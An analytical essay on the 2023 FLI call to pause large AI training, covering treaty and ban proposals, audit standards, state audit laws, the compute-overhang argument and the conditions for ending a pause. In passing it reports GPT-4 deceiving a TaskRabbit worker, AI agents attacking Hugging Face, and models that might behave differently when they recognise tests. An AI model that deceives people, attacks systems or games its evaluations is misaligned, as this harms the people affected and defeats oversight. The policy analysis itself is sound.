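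Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought FLI's request was far too weak and refused to sign the letter. In a TIME essay published on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, governments would shut down all large clusters of AI chips, track every such chip sold, and set a ceiling on training compute that fell as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He accepted that this carried some risk of nuclear war.

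The R Street Institute cited Yudkowsky's proposal as an example of "dystopian AI thinking". But his conclusion follows fairly directly from his premise that anyone who builds a superhuman AI under present conditions will probably kill everyone on Earth. If that is true, a forbidden data centre threatens every country, and even a dangerous strike on it may be the lesser risk. Most governments don't accept the premise, and for them a strike would mean risking war over an uncertain danger.

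His plan does avoid one problem with policing a narrower pause, which is that outsiders cannot easily tell what a data centre is computing. If the clusters themselves were banned, a cluster's existence would be enough to show a breach. However, customers would lose most of the services those clusters provide, which FLI did not want a pause to affect.

In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed an international ban that relied mainly on economic pressure. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who worked at the British campaign group Control AI, wrote the paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit that November. They wanted to forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, so even repeating GPT-4's training would have broken the rule. Between a lower threshold and this cap, developers would have to prove their systems safe before training them. Only a new international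 institution, called MAGIC, could exceed the cap, and it would adjust the limits as algorithms improved.

They proposed to begin with one country:

1. The American or British government would issue an order banning training above a set amount of compute.
2. It would register large AI projects and create an emergency "kill switch", with direct lines to developers and their compute suppliers. Officials would practise using it every few months, for example by having OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes.
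3. The country would draft a treaty and present it at a second summit six months after the first.
4. Within a year of the first summit, most of the major AI powers would have signed. Countries that stayed out would face sanctions and lose access to advanced chips, while those that joined would get technical help.

The first step would have run into the legal problem described above, since an American president had no clear power to issue such an order. British ministers would have needed a statute, because they can't create a ban by announcing one. The second step looks more realistic after the Fable order, which served as an unplanned test and took a few hours. However, that order tested only the withdrawal of a product by a company that cooperated.

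The diplomatic timetable was too optimistic. The summit produced no limit on training, but the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on AI risks. The declaration was an achievement, although it was not binding.

In November 2025, MIRI researchers drafted a more detailed agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would also cap training at 10^24 FLOP. Because algorithms and chips had improved since 2023, they combined the cap with monitoring of clusters as small as the equivalent of about 16 H100s and with limits on research that would make training more efficient. These measures address the way a fixed threshold becomes less effective as technology improves, but they would regulate far more people than FLI proposed to.

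The Free Beacon doubts that any such treaty would work. It says that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that American power did more than the treaty to stop others. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but later withdrew. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. The record suggests that a treaty can restrain most of its members, while outsiders need other inducements, including the security guarantees that the Free Beacon credits. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which the R Street Institute mentions, is a better example of failure, since the Soviets had signed a treaty banning such weapons, though one without inspections.

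Each country would also have had to approve an international moratorium under its own law. In the United States, the Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and Congress would probably then have to pass a statute before a court could punish an American laboratory for training a prohibited model. These steps can happen quickly once governments agree. The treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere took effect in October 1963, about two months after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it, although they had been discussing a test ban for years.

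## Independent audits and the conditions for ending the pause

A government that stopped the laboratories would also have had to decide when they could start again. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter implied that they could restart once their systems followed safety protocols that made them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The laboratories would write these protocols with independent experts, and outsiders would audit them.

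Auditors can check whether a developer followed a protocol. But a developer can follow a bad protocol, so someone also has to establish that following it makes a system safe. FLI did not say who would approve the protocols, or what would happen if the experts disagreed about them.

### "Safe beyond a reasonable doubt"

The phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" comes from criminal law, where the prosecution has to prove that the accused committed a particular act. FLI put the burden on the developer and applied the standard to everything a system might do in future for millions of users.

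In a footnote, the Future of Life Institute claimed "ample legal precedent" for this standard, citing as an example the OECD AI Principles, which say that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That requirement is much weaker, since a car can meet it even though everyone knows that some cars will crash. Elsewhere in the letter, FLI set a third test. Developers should build powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable, and the larger the possible effects, the more confident people should be. A regulator would have had to choose among these three standards, and the choice could have decided whether the pause ever ended.

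Researchers had some tests available in spring 2023. The Future of Life Institute's brief cites Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, which compares models across many tasks, and MACHIAVELLI, a new benchmark for power-seeking and unethical behaviour. It also mentions a test in which GPT-4 deceived a freelancer on the hiring site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Tests like these are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because testers only find what they look for. The institute itself wrote in the brief that general-purpose systems have unexpected and often unknown capabilities.

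Even for a known danger, testing takes a great deal of evidence. Suppose a model fails in some harmful way with probability p each time someone uses it, and testers run n independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of that happening is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below a given value, the testers need

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/p

To show that a model's failure rate is below one in a million, auditors need about 3 million trials without a failure. At a rate of one in a million, a product with 10 million conversations a day would still fail about ten times a day. This calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which they won't if people deliberately try to make the model misbehave, or if the model behaves differently during tests.

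Expert opinion couldn't have closed the gap either. FLI's brief cites a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI experts, nearly half of whom gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI's long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad". The survey asked about advanced AI in general, not the next model after GPT-4. But a jury that saw a 10% chance the accused was innocent would presumably acquit, and a panel of these experts applying the same standard to a frontier model would have had trouble approving it.

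No test available in 2023 could have shown that a model more powerful than GPT-4 was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. GPT-4 hadn't met that standard either, though FLI was content to leave it on the market. A panel could have applied the OECD's standard of "unreasonable" risk by weighing each risk against the model's benefits and the cost of reducing that risk. Its members would still have disagreed, but they could have reached a decision.

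### The auditing recommendation

Three weeks after the date on its letter, the Future of Life Institute published a policy brief whose first recommendation was that governments require independent audits and certificates. The institute complained that the United States had only a voluntary framework for AI risk, under which organisations could "accept" the risks they created for everyone else.

The recommendation covers a model that meets any one of three conditions:

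- it is general-purpose, meaning that it can do many distinct tasks, including some that nobody trained it for
- its developer trained it on large amounts of compute
- its developer intends it for situations likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing.

Auditing every AI system that is general-purpose or affects people's wellbeing would have covered far more than the pause. It would have included small chatbots and credit-scoring programs, which are far smaller than GPT-4. Auditors who had to examine all of these systems would have had less time for the few that FLI wanted to stop.

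Auditors would test each system on a range of benchmarks for risks, including whether someone could turn it into a weapon and whether it behaves unethically. To get a certificate, the developer would have to show that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks, disclose any remaining risks it considered tolerable, and have procedures for limiting the harm.

This fourth standard is also weaker than the letter's. A system with disclosed, tolerable risks may be acceptable without being safe beyond a reasonable doubt. FLI had evidently moved towards a standard that an auditor could apply.

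FLI wanted accredited auditors but did not say who would accredit them. It suggested basing the scheme on the "conformity assessments" in the EU's draft AI Act, which would check high-risk systems against common standards and sometimes require an independent assessor. In the EU, national authorities approve such assessors. FLI also thought international standards bodies could help write the standards. None of this existed for frontier models in April 2023. FLI also did not explain who would pay the auditors, which matters for their independence.

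### Certifying a model after training it

FLI wanted systems to be certified before deployment, but the pause applied to training. A laboratory could therefore have trained a model ten times the size of GPT-4 without breaking the certification rule, as long as it did not release the model. Certification would not have enforced the pause, though it would have reduced the incentive to train, since a company might have been unable to sell the result.

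Independent audits couldn't easily have ended the pause, because the auditors' benchmarks need a model that is at least partly trained. If laboratories couldn't train a model more powerful than GPT-4 until auditors had shown that it was safe, and auditors couldn't test it until a laboratory had trained it, the pause could never have ended. The auditors would have had to judge the plan for a training run instead, using evidence from smaller models, or let the laboratory train in stages and test the model after each one. Staged training is more convincing, because small models are an unreliable guide to a larger model's skills, but it would have meant allowing some of the training that the pause forbade.

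A certificate issued at release also can't prevent harm that happens before release. Someone might steal an unreleased model, or the model might do damage while its developer is testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

FLI could have based a better rule on the risk assessment that its brief required before a developer could get large amounts of compute. If an accredited auditor had to approve that assessment, the check would come at the right time, as it would under the training licences FLI's policy director later proposed.

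### What auditing has become

By late 2026, American states and companies had adopted several forms of outside review, but none was designed to enforce a pause in training.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | Could they confirm that training had stopped? | Could they stop a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit, under the developer's security rules | Afterwards, if the developer's own safety framework promised a halt | No |
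| California SB 813 | What the developer agrees to show | Only if the developer asked them to check | No |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing, since it only sets up a register of auditors | No | No |
| White House accord | Up to the company | Only with the company's cooperation | Only if the company agreed |
| Embedded evaluators | Work inside the company, on its terms | Possibly, if they can see records of chip use | Only if the company agreed |

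#### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had laws on frontier AI, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither required independent audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had also pushed unsuccessfully for audits in both states.

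According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the state's law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. This compute threshold is about five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, so a company could exceed the limit FLI proposed without being covered by the law. From 1 January 2028, each covered company has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and pay an independent auditor to check every year that it complies with the law and follows its own framework.

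The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates final passage, sets out how the audit works. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted copies of documents the company has published in redacted form. To protect its secrets, the company can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any important deviations and assesses its internal controls.

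This is a serious audit of procedures. However, FLI wanted shared protocols that would make systems safe, while each company in Illinois writes its own. An auditor could find that a company had fully complied with a weak framework.

The law does apply before a model is released. It counts anyone who starts training a frontier model as a developer, and the framework has to cover the risks of using a model inside the company. If a company committed in its framework to stop training under certain conditions, the auditor could ask for records showing whether it had stopped. The same version of the bill forbids materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework, so falsely claiming to have paused would be illegal.

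A six-month pause could begin and end between two annual audits, though, so anybody who needed to know at the time whether the company had stopped would find out months later. The auditor also has no power to stop a training run. According to the summary by Levi and colleagues, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A first fine would be less than 1% of what Altman said GPT-4 had cost to train.

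#### California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside review in 2026, CIO Dive reports. Under SB 813, a state agency will certify "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. The organisations will need suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify safety standards. The agency has until January 2028 to certify the organisations.

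The other bill, AB 1405, requires the agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters. The two laws begin to settle who decides whether an auditor is competent, which FLI left open, but they don't require any developer to give an auditor access.

Independence will be hard to achieve. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR analysed the attack with a model from the same family as the agents that had carried it out. An auditor who depends on a company for expensive tools has a reason to stay on good terms with it. This doesn't show that METR's findings were biased, and OpenAI's help made a detailed investigation possible. Still, it would be safer for a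 public body to fund audits through a levy on all large developers. Illinois already lets its agency charge developers for the cost of running its law, though not for audits.

#### Voluntary commitments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that signed it can limit what its auditor sees and ignore advice to halt a training run.

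Anthropic's promise earlier that month to let outside evaluators work inside the company was more specific, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Someone who works in the building every day is much better placed than an annual auditor to notice that a large cluster is still training. The size of that advantage depends on whether evaluators can read the chip-use logs and whether they may tell anyone outside what they find. The companies made these pledges themselves, so they can change the terms. An evaluator who thought a training run was dangerous could object, and perhaps resign publicly, but would need a contract or a statute to stop it.

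A moratorium could have used any of these auditors if the law had also given a regulator the power to act on their reports. Similarly, financial auditors examine a company's accounts, and the authorities decide whether to punish it.

### What would have happened after six months

FLI described the pause as lasting "at least 6 months" in the letter, six months in the FAQ and, in the brief, until the protocols existed. A laboratory that stopped on 22 March 2023 could have followed the FAQ and resumed on 22 September, or followed the brief and concluded that it had to wait for the protocols.

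John Villasenor predicted in his Brookings commentary that a six-month moratorium would lead to deadlock. As its end approached, some people would demand an extension, others would want the moratorium lifted, and others would propose a new framework with different prohibitions. Meanwhile, companies would not know how many people to hire, what research to fund or which products to plan.

He was probably right about the argument. The uncertainty for companies is easier to reduce, because legislators can decide in advance what happens if nobody agrees. They could write a law that expires after six months unless Congress renews it, in which case a divided Congress would let training resume. Or they could write one that stays in force until a regulator finds that the laboratories have met certain conditions, in which case an undecided regulator would keep the halt going. FLI's demand for proof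 of safety fits the second kind of law, but its six-month figure made the proposal sound like the first.

Soon after the letter appeared, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked its signatories, in a blog post titled *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, why they had chosen six months rather than six weeks or six years. He also asked how they would know that it was safe to resume, or at least that the risks of pausing had come to exceed those of continuing. Otherwise, he thought, the same precautionary reasoning could justify a pause forever. Aaronson was spending the year at OpenAI working on AI safety theory, but he wrote for himself. He was open to a pause under other circumstances, and said that one major tragedy caused by a generative model might persuade him.

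Aaronson reported one explanation for the pause's six-month length, from a colleague who had signed the letter. Academics had begun writing papers about ChatGPT's safety, but OpenAI released GPT-4 a few months later and made their work obsolete. Aaronson joked that six months was just long enough to get papers into AI conferences. Outsiders can't audit a system properly if its developer replaces it before they finish. But that is a reason to slow down releases rather than pause training, because a new model doesn't make papers obsolete until it is released.

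His second question is harder to answer, though his wording suggests a test. A regulator could lift the halt when it judged that continuing it was riskier than ending it. That would require a judgement about probabilities, as the OECD standard does, but not proof that a system is safe. Aaronson noted that Yudkowsky did have a clear condition for resuming, which was that people understand AI systems well enough to explain mathematically why the systems wouldn't do anything bad. Nobody in 2023 was close to doing that, so in practice the condition meant an indefinite ban.

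One reader of the post, Alexis Hunt, suggested a deadline of 18 months. The deadline had to be long enough for a government to write proper rules and short enough to make it do so. Hunt argued that if the deadline was too short, the government would miss it and extend it, and after one extension it would have little reason to refuse another.

The Future of Life Institute all but accepted that six months was too short when it conceded in the FAQ that its governance measures would take longer. It hoped the pause would "help channel the political will" for them. Later experience suggests these measures would have taken much longer. The first compulsory audits in Illinois are due almost five years after the letter, and California's register of auditors almost six. Legislators would surely have moved faster with the whole industry waiting, but hardly fast enough for trained auditors and accepted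 standards to exist by September 2023.

### The overhang argument

Some critics thought that even a pause everyone obeyed would be dangerous when it ended. Developers make better models by using more chips and better methods, and both would keep accumulating during a halt in training. Once the halt ended, laboratories could use them all at once, and capabilities might jump. People call this unused capacity a "compute overhang" or "hardware overhang".

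In September 2023, AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a pause. One of her main arguments was that safety depends on trying things, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, which is easier if each model is only slightly more capable than the last. A pause would also limit safety researchers to testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4.

The size of the jump depends on how long the halt lasts. Epoch found that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. If the compute available to laboratories kept growing at that rate during a pause of t years, the largest possible run would grow by

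5^t

Over six months (t = 0.5), the factor is about 2.2. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the combined factor is 15^t.

| Length of halt | Growth in compute | Growth including better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2 times | 3.9 times |
| 1 year | 5 times | 15 times |
| 2 years | 25 times | 225 times |
| 3 years | 125 times | about 3,400 times |

A factor of 2.2 would have taken the largest run from GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to about 4.7 × 10^25, slightly less than Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. By FLI's figures, OpenAI had used about 71 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, which it had released less than three years earlier, although there were intermediate models. The extra jump after a six-month pause would therefore have been small by the industry's standards, but after a three-year pause it could have been very large.

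These are upper estimates, because they assume that the pause slows nothing except training. Chips improve much more slowly than fivefold a year. The computing power that a given sum buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, or about 15% every six months. Most of the growth in training runs came from companies spending more to use more chips for longer. A company that couldn't train a new model might postpone some of that spending, or use the chips to serve customers. Algorithmic progress might slow too, since researchers would have fewer large runs to test new methods on.

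A regulator could also lift the limit gradually. Suppose it froze the largest runs for six months and then wanted them to return to the old trend over the next six. The trend would have risen fivefold in that year, so the limit would have to rise fivefold in six months, or about 31% a month instead of the usual 14% or so. There would be no sudden jump, but growth would be more than twice as fast as usual until the industry had caught up. A comment on Belrose's essay *AI pause will likely backfire* describes this outcome, in which powerful AI arrives later but the last stretch before it is shorter.

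Belrose doubted that governments would manage to end a pause gradually. She expected a fight over when to lift the pause that would have little to do with the state of safety research, and growing pressure to end it quickly as countries outside it caught up. Her prediction is plausible for a pause of several years, which would give rivals time to catch up, but less plausible for one of six months, which in 2023 would have left American laboratories in the lead.

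Another reply is that the overhang matters only if nothing else has changed by the time the pause ends. A comment in the same discussion calls the merely temporary pause a straw man, since a pause is useful only if governments use it to build institutions that keep reducing the risk afterwards. If auditors and a regulator were ready on the first day after the pause, they could hold back a suspiciously large jump. This argument supports a pause that lasts until those institutions exist, but not one with a fixed six-month limit.

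### A date or a condition

Belrose wrote her essay for a September 2023 debate about pausing AI, organised by Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. Scott Alexander surveyed the debate the next month in *Pause For Thought*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed FLI's letter, but none defended a plain six-month pause. Alexander called the letter a "watered-down compromise" that people had signed to show support for something else.

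Apart from the overhang, he gave two main reasons. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. And after the six months, everyone would be roughly back where they started, except that any country or company that ignored the pause would have gained ground. The first reason fits OpenAI, which said it was not training GPT-5, but not Google, which had Gemini in training by May.

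Alexander sorted the alternatives by when a halt would start and what would end it. The table adds the version in FLI's brief.

| Proposal | When it starts | What ends it | How easily outsiders could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Now | Six months pass | Very easily |
| FLI's brief | Now | Protocols make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt | No accepted test |
| Surgical pause | Just before AI becomes dangerous | Rivals are about to catch up | With difficulty, since they have to estimate the lead |
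| Regulatory pause | Now | A working regulator exists | Fairly easily |
| Total stop | Now | No planned end | Not applicable |

The surgical pause is meant to begin when a laboratory is on the verge of building something dangerous, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models. If its rivals were two years behind, the laboratory would stop for a little less than two years. The leading laboratory could in theory do this alone, but as Astral Codex Ten points out, it might not know how close it was to dangerous AI or how large its lead was. A regulator would have the same difficulty, and the laboratory would have a strong incentive to say that the dangerous moment hadn't come yet.

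David Manheim's proposed regulatory pause would last only until governments had set up an agency resembling the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency would quickly approve small systems and new uses of existing ones, and examine frontier models for dangerous abilities, for example by asking them to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. Of the four alternatives, this is the closest to FLI's letter, and it has a much better condition for ending the pause, because people can see whether an agency has staff, tests and legal powers even if they disagree about whether any AI system is safe.

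It also moves the hard decision to the agency, which could be too strict or too lenient. Alexander expected it to be too strict, pointing to American nuclear regulation, which he credited with preventing both major accidents and new power stations since 1975. He overstated both effects. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and dozens of reactors opened in the following decade. But drug approval, another of his examples, does take years. A more serious problem is that an AI system might behave well in the agency's tests because it recognised them as tests. Participants who expected that, such as Rob Bensinger, preferred a total stop.

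Matthew Barnett, another participant, worried that any conditional pause could become permanent. He argued that governments had made some earlier moratoriums permanent, including bans on certain kinds of genetic engineering. But biologists lifted the recombinant DNA moratorium within a year, and the American government ended its pause on gain-of-function funding after three years. Both groups lifted their restrictions once there was a procedure for doing the work under supervision, without waiting for proof that the research was safe.

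After the debate, Manheim thought that its participants differed mostly in their predictions and hardly at all in their values. Those who expected AI systems to be safe opposed a pause, and he thought most of the others were willing to look at evidence that a particular system was safe. If he was right, the two sides could at least have discussed in advance what evidence should end a pause. For FLI's pause, they might have agreed on a date for the first review, a regulator to carry it out, and a list of dangerous abilities to test for. They would also have had to agree on whether training could resume if the regulator wasn't ready by that date.
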